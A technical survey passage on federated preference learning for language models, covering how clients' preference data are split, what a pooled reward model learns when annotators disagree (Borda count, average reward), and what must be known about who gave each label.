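A Dirichlet draw produces a list of random shares that add up to 1. It is often used to draw a separate mix of topics for each client. With three topics (cooking, law and physics) and a small parameter α, the first draw might be 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. A client with 500 comparisons would then get 425 about cooking, 65 about law and 10 about physics. The draw for the next client might be 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, so almost all of its comparisons would be about physics. With α at 100, both clients would get close to a third of their comparisons from each topic.

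The effect of α has a simple measure. For K topics, two comparisons from the same client concern the same topic with probability

(α + 1) / (Kα + 1)

With 18 topics and α = 0.3, this is 1.3/6.4, or about 20%. An even mix would give 1/18, or 5.6%. So a typical client is about as concentrated as one whose comparisons are split evenly among five topics.

The split assigns pooled votes to clients by subject, not by person. Wu and colleagues also put each question on only one client, so the data cannot show two clients disagreeing about the same pair. Readers of a legal forum may well value different things from readers of a cooking forum, but one reward function can fit both because the prompt shows which forum is meant. Lowering α makes the clients more specialized without introducing conflicting preferences. This experiment tests clients with different prompts, shared judgments and moderately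 unequal amounts of data, from 260 to 4,393 comparisons each.

The image-and-text experiments in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* have a similar limitation. The paper's definition of heterogeneity includes preference annotations, but in its question-answering task, better alignment means higher accuracy. A question about a photograph normally has a correct answer, so one reward function could favor that answer for everyone.

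### Clients that follow a rule

Researchers can also create differences by deciding what each client prefers. HH-RLHF has separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Koo and colleagues give half the clients only helpfulness comparisons and the other half only harmlessness comparisons, and describe the result as conflicting preferences. They also try 70/30 and 80/20 splits, with each group as the majority in turn.

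Clients that hold the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF conflict less than this division suggests, because no pair receives opposite labels. The prompts also differ, since the workers who made the harmlessness comparisons were trying to provoke harmful answers. A single reward function could fit both kinds of client by scoring a clear recipe above a vague one and a refusal above instructions for making poison. The two criteria do conflict on some prompts, such as a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller. The differences between these clients' data therefore come partly from different prompts and partly from conflicting preferences, and nobody has established in what proportion.

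The synthetic dataset by Kim and colleagues is a much cleaner test. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote two responses to each of 52,000 prompts. For half the prompts, one response is elementary and the other is at PhD level. For the other half, one is humorous and the other isn't. The 40 clients fall into four groups, one for each combination of tastes. A client who prefers elementary and humorous responses would disagree on every pair with one who prefers PhD-level and non-humorous responses. Clients from two groups that share one taste would disagree on half the pairs.

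Each client holds 650 comparisons of each type, which makes 26,000 per type across the 40 clients, exactly the number available. Presumably, then, each pair goes to only one client, and no pair in the training data has contradictory labels. A model that memorized every prompt could fit all the labels, but it would fail on new prompts because nothing in a prompt shows which group is asking. It therefore makes sense to define conflict by how clients would label a pair, whether or not they have both seen it.

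In the balanced version, each of the four groups has 10 clients. In the unbalanced version, the groups have 15, 15, 5 and 5, so 30 clients prefer elementary answers and 10 prefer PhD-level ones, but the clients are still split 20 to 20 on humor.

Other experiments give clients the same criteria with different weights. Fan and colleagues distributed 50,000 IMDb film reviews evenly over five clients. Client k's reward is λ_k times a sentiment score plus (1 − λ_k) times a fluency score, so a formula replaces human labels. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) describes each client's preferences by a vector of weights, one for each objective. Its experiments use the preference datasets Fed-ChatbotPA and UltraFeedback. In a preliminary test on UltraFeedback, 15 clients hold 20 examples each, and the objectives are helpfulness,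 honesty and truthfulness.

Different weights produce opposite labels only when the criteria favor different responses. Suppose response a scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while b scores 1 and 2. A client that puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness values them at 2.6 and 1.2 and picks a. A client with the weights reversed values them at 1.4 and 1.8 and picks b. If a were better on both criteria, every client would pick it whatever the weights. The amount of conflict in such an experiment therefore depends on how many pairs involve a trade-off and how far apart the weights are.

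### Clients that are populations

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), which presents a method for combining the rewards of several groups, uses survey answers as preference data. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, and each country is a client. OpinionQA covers the United States, and its clients are groups defined by characteristics such as political affiliation, income or region. Each data point is the share of a group that chooses each option, rather than a comparison between two responses.

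An advantage of surveys is that different groups answer the same questions. If 70% of respondents in one country and 30% in another answer yes, a model that must give one distribution cannot match both. When each country is a client, this conflict is between national averages, and the 30% who answered no in the first country have no client of their own. OpinionQA records each respondent's income, region and political affiliation, so one person's answers can count toward several clients.

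The targets are also partly artificial. Each country answered only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues use PluralLLM, the federated predictor of group preferences, to estimate every group's distribution from a few of its real answers. They treat these estimates as the truth in both training and evaluation. If the predictor makes two countries look more alike than they are, the experiment will understate the conflict between them. Opinions about religion or the economy are also quite different from judgments about which of two responses is more useful.

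### Real annotators and shared pairs

A direct test of conflicting preferences would need many people to label the same pairs, with an ID that links each person's labels. HelpSteer2 meets the first requirement. According to Xu and colleagues, it originally gave only the mean scores from five annotators, but an update added the individual annotations. To treat each annotator as a client, researchers would still need to know which ratings on different prompts came from the same person. PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people rated their own conversations with language models, has IDs that link each person's ratings. But its participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them rarely judged the same pair.

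None of the federated experiments in the table uses either dataset. Xu and colleagues add that most major public preference datasets have only one annotator per example or merge several annotators' labels into one, which leaves few alternatives. Researchers can use data from real people whose disagreement is hard to measure, as in TL;DR and Fed-ChatbotPA. They can also use simulated annotators, as in the synthetic styles, where the disagreement is known.

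## What one shared reward model learns when annotators disagree

When annotators give opposite labels to the same pair, a shared reward model must assign that pair a single reward margin. The loss determines this margin, which generally isn't the average of the annotators' own reward differences and can even have the opposite sign from that average.

### One pair of responses

Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B, and let p̄ be the average of their probabilities of picking A. With enough labels, p̄ is also the share of labels that favor A. If the model gives A the probability q, the average loss per label is

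−p̄ log q − (1 − p̄) log(1 − q)

The derivative with respect to q is (q − p̄) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p̄ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p̄. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, described reward training as matching choice probabilities in this way and warned that it could go wrong when annotators have diverse viewpoints.

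To give A the probability p̄, the model needs a margin of log[p̄ / (1 − p̄)], the log-odds of the average probability. Each annotator's reward difference is the log-odds of that annotator's own probability, so the average reward difference is the average of the log-odds, which generally differs from the log-odds of the average.

| Group | Share of annotators | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of picking A |
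|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | +1 | 0.731 |
| Minority | 30% | −3 | 0.047 |
| Average | | −0.2 | 0.526 |

B's average reward is 0.2 higher than A's. But A wins 52.6% of the comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of about +0.10, so the fitted model ranks A first.

A stronger objection from the minority would not change this. If the minority's difference were −10 instead of −3, the average difference would fall to −2.3, but annotators would still pick A 51.2% of the time, because the majority's labels alone contribute 0.7 × 0.731 = 0.512. The logistic curve is nearly flat below −3, so someone who already picks B 95% of the time can't pick it much more often.

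The model doesn't always follow the majority either. If the majority preferred A by only 0.5, A's win rate would be 45% and the model would rank B first. With the minority at −3, the fitted model and the average rank A and B in opposite orders when the majority's preference for A lies between about 0.82 and 1.29. The fitted margin and the average are almost equal when all preferences are weak, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. For example, dividing both groups' differences by ten gives a fitted margin of −0.019 and an average of −0.020.

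*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income users a great deal.

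### Many responses and the Borda count

With more than two responses, one score per response has to produce the margins for all the pairs. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation for each response a:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p̄(a, b)

Both sums run over the other responses b. Training makes each response's predicted total win rate match its observed total, though not necessarily its win rate against any one other response. Raising a response's score raises its predicted total, so a response that wins more often overall must get a higher score.

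Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of beating another response when a random annotator compares the two. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter places lower. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any response any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to DPO and to other ways of drawing responses. The ranking then follows a weighted Borda count, in which rivals that are drawn more often count for more.

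The Borda count can favor a response that nobody likes much. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it ranks first. The fitted margin is only 0.013. A language model trained with a strong penalty for moving away from its reference model would therefore barely change, but a search for the highest-scoring response would pick medium every time.

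The ranking also depends on which responses people compare. Suppose half the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5. Shirali and colleagues show that if the first two responses are equally common, raising the third's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second response to the first, even with unlimited data.

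To see how common such changes are, they estimated group rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them and the top option for 136. The respondents had answered multiple-choice questions rather than compared chatbot responses, so the frequencies may differ for chatbot comparisons.

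Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if individual deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and a mild technical requirement is met. A political joke and a dry factual answer would violate this condition, because people differ much more about the joke. They also prove that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward even when, for every pair, most labels favor the response with the higher average.

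Annotators can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting. In the summary example, someone who wants long summaries could claim to prefer short ones to medium ones. This lowers medium's win rate and leaves long's unchanged.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, both separately and together. They then tested the models on pairs of a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, in which a manipulative prompt had produced harmful content. The harmlessness model scored the jailbroken response higher in 3.7% of cases, the helpfulness model in 52.4%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model was nearly as accurate on helpfulness as the helpfulness model (68.2% versus 72.6%). The combined model's results are a compromise, but this test can't show whether it is the compromise the Borda count predicts. A small synthetic experiment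 in the same paper compared learned rewards with the Borda count directly, and they matched closely.

### When one score per response can fit the pooled preferences

A scalar reward can match each response's total win rate without matching the win rate of every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that, if the compared pairs connect all the responses and no win rate is 0 or 1, a scalar reward can reproduce every pair's win rate if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of a three-response cycle that fails this condition. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next, so the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

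The condition can fail without a majority cycle or even opposed preferences. Suppose half the annotators give responses a, b and c the rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The pooled win rates are 0.616 for a over b, 0.616 for b over c, and 0.690 for a over c. Their log-odds are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.80, but under a scalar reward the last would equal the sum of the first two, 0.94. The best-fitting reward has margins of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.85, which give the right order and slightly wrong win rates, so failing the condition is not always serious.

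Dong and colleagues add that the features a reward model can distinguish also matter. They split the loss above the theoretical minimum into two parts, one from treating different responses as identical and one from preferences that no scalar reward can fit. In their three-way cycle, a model that cannot distinguish the first and third responses must give that pair a probability of one half, although the true win rate is one third. A model with richer features can distinguish them, but its scalar reward still cannot fit the whole cycle. In tests on jokes and sushi rankings, adding features reduced the loss from treating different responses as identical but increased the loss from preferences that no scalar reward can fit. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

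If a richer model keeps all the old features, it can leave the new ones unused, so its best achievable loss cannot be higher than the simpler model's. Any increase in the total loss must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the model. Richer features reveal more of the conflict that already exists among annotators.

Nonzero cycle sums also occur in practice. Xing finds larger ones in Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would explain. But Xing also shows that even annotators with identical values can produce them if they notice some differences between responses more easily than others.

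### The argument for average reward

If the Borda count is a poor target, what should a shared model aim for? Shirali and colleagues answer that it should maximize the average reward, and that this requires information about the annotators. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People belong to types. Each type has its own reward function, and its choices follow a rule such as Bradley-Terry.
2. One model must serve all types.
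3. Choices reveal a type's rewards only up to an additive constant, because only differences affect choices.
4. The data cannot determine these constants, so they must not affect how the combined reward ranks responses.
5. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant, meets this requirement.
6. Unequal weights would need a special justification, so everyone should count equally. The combined reward is then the average.
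7. Anonymous labels don't determine which response has the highest average reward, so the developer needs to know something about who gave which label.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose response a gives two people rewards of 2 and 1, while b gives them 0 and 4. The max-min rule, which picks the response with the higher reward for whoever is worse off, picks a because its lower reward is 1 and b's is 0. Now subtract 3 from both of the second person's rewards, which doesn't change any of that person's choices. The rewards become 2 and −2 for a, and 0 and 1 for b, so the same rule picks b. The average reward is 0.5 higher for b in both cases.

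This step covers only rules that compute a response's combined reward from the rewards for that response alone. The Borda count also uses the rewards of the other responses, and Shirali and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it passes the test in the fourth step. They therefore argue against it because of its practical drawbacks, such as its dependence on sampling, and not from the proof.

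The seventh step follows from the 70/30 example, where A wins 52.6% of the comparisons but the average reward favors B. In a second population, where everyone prefers A by 0.10, A also wins 52.6% of the comparisons, and the average reward favors A. If the developer sees one anonymous label per person, the two populations produce identical data, so no algorithm can identify the option with the higher average reward in both. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any continuous choice model.

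### How much average reward a pooled model can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. It divides the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method achieves, and defines the method's distortion as the largest value of this ratio over all populations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how consistently people choose the response they prefer. At β = 5, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 1, the maximum, picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

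With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, this bound on distortion is about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method achieves only about 40% of the highest possible average. For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF and DPO is at least about twice the bound. If the model must also stay close to a reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially with β.

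An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, essentially reaches the bound in both settings. It looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted mix. This is consistent with the seventh step because the method guarantees a fraction of the best average but doesn't always find the best response. A developer can therefore improve on the usual pooled reward without knowing who gave each label.

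These are worst cases. Shirali and colleagues tested a more ordinary conflict by simulating three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a method that used a label from every user type for each pair matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The standard reward model was mostly right, but the researchers chose the rewards, and preferences about length may be easier to reconcile than others.

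### Are rewards comparable between people?

Averaging rewards across annotators assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. The Bradley-Terry model defines a unit by choices, so a person whose reward for A is 1 higher than for B picks A with odds of about 2.7 to 1. But two people with the same odds may not gain equally from getting A.

The third premise leaves the constants undetermined but treats the scale of each person's rewards as fixed. If the scales were undetermined too, the reasoning that ruled out max-min would also rule out the average. Suppose the developer rescales everyone's rewards so that the response they prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. In the 70/30 example, the differences become +1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, so the average is +0.4 and A is now better. The original result in favor of B depends on treating the minority's more consistent choices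 as a sign that they have more at stake.

Any rule that weighs one person's gain against another's loss has to put their utilities on a common scale, so this objection applies to all such rules, not just the average. Giving everyone's utility the same range is also a choice, since it gives a person who hardly cares as much influence as one who cares deeply. Gölz and colleagues build their convention for comparing people into the model by bounding everyone's utility and using the same β for all. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

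Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. One very large reward can affect the average without limit. The pooled loss limits that effect, but the same limit caused the problem in the Pell Grant case.

### Does choice noise reveal strength of preference?

Even if people's true rewards were comparable, their labels might not reveal them. The standard model takes near-random choices as a sign that someone barely cares. But the person may be tired, or may have missed an important error in a fluent answer. Xing models this by multiplying the true reward difference by an attention factor β, a different quantity from the β of Gölz and colleagues, and adding a default tendency η, such as a habit of picking the first response:

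log-odds of the choice = η + β × (true reward difference)

Comparisons alone cannot separate the three quantities. A log-odds of 1 could come from a difference of 1 seen with full attention, or from a difference of 4 seen with a quarter of that attention.

Xing also examines a dataset of perceptual comparisons, in which people judge what they see rather than what they like. Some people's choices responded six times as sharply as others' to the same difference. If the minority in the 70/30 example were six times as attentive as the majority, its −3 would correspond to only −0.5 on the majority's scale. The average would then be +0.55, and A would be better. Differences in attention to chatbot responses may be smaller, but a much smaller difference would be enough to change the answer.

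Knowing who gave each label doesn't solve this problem. The labels on a phone can show that its owner chooses consistently, but not whether that is because the owner cares more or reads more carefully. Response times may help, since Xing finds that they contain information the labels lack about how strong a preference is. If someone never chooses inconsistently, the data also set no upper limit on the strength of their preference, so an annotator could gain influence over an average by answering with perfect consistency.

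### Must one model serve everyone?

Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for the second premise. The system may not know a user's type when it answers, and a common standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. The first reason applies to a public chatbot without accounts but not to a phone with one owner, which can store a setting or a small private model.

Dropping this premise can help more than choosing a better average. In the 70/30 example, compared with giving everyone B, giving everyone A lowers the average reward by 0.2, while giving each group its preferred response raises it by 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

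The second reason is harder to dismiss. When a doctor is wrong about a drug interaction, as in the earlier example, a shared model could learn from the answers of colleagues who know better. A developer might therefore personalize tone and length but keep medical facts the same for everyone. A single model can also do better than either response A or B when it can write a third, such as a short answer followed by the details.

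### What federation changes

If optimization were perfect, federation would change nothing here, because the pooled objective doesn't depend on where the labels are stored.

What the clients hold, and how the server weights them, does determine whose choices go into the average. Let wₖ be client k's weight, qₖ the share of its comparisons that concern a given pair, and pₖ its probability of picking A. The fitted probability for that pair is

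p̄ = Σ wₖ qₖ pₖ / Σ wₖ qₖ

Suppose everyone in the 70/30 example has a phone, and each member of the minority makes twice as many comparisons as each member of the majority. If the server weights phones by their number of comparisons, A's win rate falls to 0.416 and the model ranks B first. If it weights phones equally, the win rate is again 0.526 and A comes first. The shares qₖ can also vary from pair to pair, with mostly lawyers judging one pair and mostly students judging another. The Borda count theorem assumes the same mix of annotators for every pair, which real clients who write their own prompts will not provide.

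Imperfect optimization can also reverse the learned ranking. Suppose the model's only parameter is its margin on this one pair, and each client has enough labels to reflect its choice probabilities accurately. If clients take one small gradient step per round, federated averaging settles at the pooled optimum, +0.10. If they train to convergence before each upload, their margins reach +1 and −3, and the server's weighted average is −0.2. This equals the average reward difference, so client drift has changed the result from the Borda ranking to the one Shirali and colleagues recommend.

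The coincidence depends on the reward being linear in the parameters. In a neural network, averaging the parameters doesn't average the rewards. The coincidence also requires every client to have a finite optimum, which a client that always picks B doesn't have.

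## What must be known about who gave each label

Anonymous labels don't determine which response has the highest average reward. They also leave a more basic matter open: whether annotators have different tastes at all or merely choose at random. How much a developer can learn depends on what connects the labels to people. From least to most information, the cases are:

1. Anonymous labels: the developer has comparisons and no information about who made them.
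2. Linked labels: the developer knows that certain comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is.
3. Group labels: each comparison carries the annotator's group, such as a country or a profession.
4. A known person with many labels: one annotator has made enough comparisons for a separate reward function.

The order is only approximate, because group labels need not show which comparisons came from the same person. Comparisons marked "Mexico" show how Mexican annotators choose on average, but not whether any one of them chooses consistently.

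When each client is a phone with one user, federated storage automatically links the labels that came from the same person, and the server doesn't need a name. A hospital client's labels are linked this way only if the hospital records which clinician gave each one. Even on a phone, the training method has to use the link, which the pooled objective doesn't do.

### Two populations with the same win rates

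A property of a population is identifiable if populations that differ in it always produce different data.

Suppose people judge a brief, a medium and a detailed answer. Those who like brevity give them rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and those who like detail give them −2, 0 and 2. In a divided population, 60% like brevity and 40% like detail. In a mostly indifferent population, 20% like brevity and 80% give all three answers the same reward. Let m be the reward difference between the shorter and the longer answer for someone who likes brevity. The shorter answer then wins with probability

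divided: 0.6 σ(m) + 0.4 σ(−m) = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(m)

mostly indifferent: 0.2 σ(m) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(m)

The two are equal for every pair, so no number of anonymous comparisons can separate the populations. Richer data can:

| | Divided | Mostly indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Brief beats medium | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Brief beats detailed | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| One person, asked twice about brief and medium, gives different answers | 21.0% | 44.2% |
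| Medium wins when people pick the best of three | 11.7% | 29.0% |

The difference matters for personalization. Giving everyone the brief answer yields an average reward of 0.4 in both populations. Giving each person their favorite raises the average to 2 in the divided population and leaves it at 0.4 in the other.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, also allow for people who have no preference but must choose. They prove that anonymous labels, unless unanimous, reveal the overall split but not whether it comes from random choices, firm opposing views or a lack of preference. A developer therefore needs more than such labels to justify a choice between averaging out the disagreement, personalizing and asking further questions.

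### When anonymous labels are enough

The two populations above are unusual because one taste is the exact reverse of the other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, show that such exceptions are rare when there are exactly two types of annotator. If each type follows the Bradley-Terry model and there are at least five items, the win rates of all pairs determine both types' rewards and their shares of the population, except on a set of parameters with measure zero. This property, called generic identifiability, means that parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being an exception.

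Five is a plausible number if we count unknowns and equations. With n items, each of the two types has n − 1 free rewards, and the share of the first type is one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. There are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, each of which gives one equation. Four items give 7 unknowns and only 6 equations, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 equations. But having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry to prove the result.

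The theorem assumes that win rates are known exactly. Two populations that are nearly mirror images can be distinguished in theory, but their win rates may differ so little that a developer would need an enormous number of labels to tell them apart. In language-model data, most pairs of responses get only one label, so their win rates are unknown.

In a simulation, Dumoulin and colleagues recovered the preferences of two annotators without knowing which one gave each label. The annotators compare coffees served at random temperatures. One likes iced coffee and gives 40% of the labels, and the other likes hot coffee. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. A mixture of two models, in which the probability of a label is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, recovered both annotators' preferences.

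The extra assumption is that there are exactly two annotators and that each follows the Bradley-Terry rule. Win rates calculated from the simulation's preferences show how this helps. Hot and lukewarm coffee each beat iced coffee 60% of the time, and hot beats lukewarm about 57% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry annotator could not produce these rates, because hot and lukewarm would have to be equally good to do equally well against iced. Two annotators could, since the one who likes hot coffee gives 60% of the labels and prefers anything warmer to iced coffee. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, a single annotator with unusual habits could produce them too.

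The same approach failed when Dumoulin and colleagues tried it on a language model with one simulated annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. Sentences vary in far more ways than temperature does. The annotators were also equally common and had nearly opposite tastes, which is close to the exceptional case in the theorem.

### One choice among three responses

Another way to separate populations is to ask annotators to rank three or more responses instead of comparing two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, claim that with infinitely many users but finite data from each, these rankings identify people's preferences and binary comparisons don't. They assume a linear reward, β · ψ(x, y), where ψ lists known features of the prompt x and response y, and β is a person's weights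 on those features.

The proof of the negative part uses a population in which half the people have weights β and half have −β. Every response then wins half its comparisons, whatever β is. The positive part comes from econometrics. One choice of the best among at least three responses, from each of infinitely many users, identifies the whole distribution of β under three further conditions:

- The features of the responses vary freely in a region around zero.
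- A person's weights are independent of the prompts and responses that the person sees.
- The moments of the distribution of β (the averages of its powers) are finite and don't grow too fast, which holds for a normal distribution.

The second condition is doubtful on phones, where people write their own prompts.

The negative proof covers only one comparison per user, so the claim about finite data is too broad. The function σ(v) − ½ changes sign when v does, so the labels of people with opposite tastes cancel. The product of two such terms keeps its sign when both values of v change sign, so two labels from the same person contain information that a single label lacks. Single labels determine the odd moments of the distribution, and such pairs determine the even ones. Together they determine the distribution under the conditions of the three-way theorem, provided the pairs vary just as freely.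 With unlimited phones, two ordinary comparisons on each would therefore also be enough in principle.

### Two labels from the same person

The simplest use of linked labels is to ask the same person the same question twice. In both example populations, two randomly chosen people disagree about the brief and medium answers 48.8% of the time. A person disagrees with their own earlier label 21.0% of the time in the divided population and 44.2% in the other, so the gap between the two rates is 27.8 or 4.6 percentage points. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap is exactly half the persistent disagreement, which they define as the variance between people's average labels when the two possible labels count as +1 and −1.

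Asking a person the same question twice can show how random their choices are only if the two answers are independent given the person's taste. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firm preference even if they first chose at random. Repeated questions also can't distinguish people who choose at random from people who have no preference. Telling them apart requires a "no preference" button.

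For a single question and a 5% chance of error, the guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of labels and 36,000 ordinary labels. These numbers are based on the simulation, where the true values lie at least 0.13 from the thresholds that determine what the developer should do. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer labels were enough in the simulation, but the simulated data came directly from the constructions in the proofs.

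Shirali and colleagues need only two labels per annotator, and these can concern different prompts, as they usually would on a phone. They train a model on linked pairs of comparisons to predict the probability that a person makes both of two given choices. Entering the same comparison twice then gives an estimate of how much choice probabilities vary between people, without anyone having answered the same question twice. From this they estimate V, the variance between people of the reward difference, and correct the probability in the DPO loss:

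P(A beats B) ≈ σ(m̄) + ½ σ″(m̄) V

Here m̄ is the average reward difference, which the language model should learn, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator can't recover V from anonymous labels.

Two labels per annotator therefore give a better approximation of the average reward, but not the exact ranking. For a single pair, if V is below 4, the formula gives a probability above one half exactly when m̄ is positive, so the correction can change the size of the fitted margin but not its sign. In the earlier 70/30 example, V is 3.36, and the corrected loss still ranks A first although B has the higher average reward. With many responses, changes in the margins can alter the ranking. In a simulation with 40 possible responses, ordinary DPO favored a compromise, while the corrected version favored the responses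 with the highest average reward. The corrected version came closer to the optimal model when Shirali and colleagues made the correction stronger than their theory suggests.

A phone with 13 comparisons has 78 linked pairs of comparisons, although the pairs aren't independent. Both comparisons in a pair are on the same phone, so phones could train the joint model by federated averaging. Shirali and colleagues didn't run their method in a federated system.

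### A label from every group

Shirali and colleagues require one label from every type of annotator on every pair for direct training to give exact results. Suppose two equally common types have reward differences of +1 and −3 between A and B. Both pick A with probability 0.731 × 0.047, or 3.5%, and both pick B with probability 25.6%. When they agree, the log-odds of A are −2, the sum of the two reward differences. Dividing by the number of types gives the average difference, −1.

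This method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which is 71% of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss of this kind can use those pairs and still find the optimal model, even with unlimited data. Their experiment doesn't show the effect of discarding this data, because they drew new simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. Doing this with real people would be expensive and might never succeed if they held firm opposite views.

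One proposal is to fit a separate reward function for each type of annotator and average the results, which uses all the labels and doesn't require every type to judge the same pairs. If each client is one group, it can fit its reward function locally. But labels within a group may still be anonymous, in which case the identifiability problem also arises within the group. For example, we can't tell from a country's win rates alone whether its people are divided or indifferent.

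### Enough labels to fit one person

With enough comparisons from one person, the developer needs no assumptions about other people. For a linear reward with d features, Chidambaram and colleagues show that d sufficiently different pairs determine a person's weights if the choice probability for each pair is known. A reward with 768 features would need at least 768 pairs, and more in practice, because a single label gives only a noisy estimate of the choice probability. The chatbot users in Fed-ChatbotPA made about 13 comparisons each.

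Each person needs to give far fewer labels if people's tastes share a structure. *Preference Completion* (2015) studies d₁ users who compare items from a shared list of d₂ items. It assumes the table of their scores has rank r, meaning r underlying dimensions explain everyone's tastes. Up to a constant factor, r(1 + d₂/d₁) log²(d₁ + d₂) comparisons per user are then enough, compared with r d₂ log d₂ if each user's data are fitted alone. With 10,000 users, 1,000 items and five dimensions, these formulas give about 480 and 35,000 comparisons per user. But on phones people rarely judge the same responses, so a model would have to relate the responses through their features.

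### Expectation-maximization DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, which uses linked labels to infer each annotator's type while training one language model per type. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard method for data that come from several hidden sources. The developer chooses the number of types, K, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Create K copies of the fine-tuned language model and set each type's share of the population, ηₖ, to 1/K. The copies must then receive different starting data. If they stayed identical, each would explain every annotator equally well and they would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues obtain a first assignment from K-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm.
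2. Estimate each annotator's type. For annotator i, multiply the probabilities that model k gives to all of that annotator's labels, then multiply by ηₖ. Dividing by the sum over all models gives the probability γᵢₖ that annotator i is of type k:

   γᵢₖ = ηₖ Πⱼ Pₖ(label j of annotator i) / Σₗ ηₗ Πⱼ Pₗ(label j of annotator i)

3. Set each ηₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over all annotators. Refit each model with the DPO loss, weighting annotator i's comparisons by γᵢₖ in model k.
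4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, each with its own model. The first model gives brief answers a 70% chance of winning, and the second gives them 30%. An annotator who picks the brief answer in four of five comparisons belongs to the first type with probability 0.93, so those five comparisons count with weight 0.93 in the first model and 0.07 in the second. After a single comparison in which the annotator picked the brief answer, the probability would be only 0.70.

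Step 2 could run entirely on the client, because it requires only that client's comparisons, the current models and the shares. The client would score its own labels under each model without training anything. FedBiscuit's grouping of clients by validation loss resembles an all-or-nothing version of this step. In step 3, the server needs only the average of the γᵢₖ to update the shares. The refit becomes K parallel runs of federated DPO, in which each client's influence on model k is proportional to γᵢₖ and to its number of comparisons. Each refit would take many rounds, so a practical version would probably update the estimates of type every few rounds. With four types and adapters of 8 MB, a client would download 32 MB and upload 32 MB per round. The updates it sends could also reveal its type.

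The method assumes that annotators of every type see the same mix of prompts. If phone users of one type mostly ask about law and those of another mostly ask about cooking, the models may specialize in topics, and the algorithm may then group clients by topic instead of preference.

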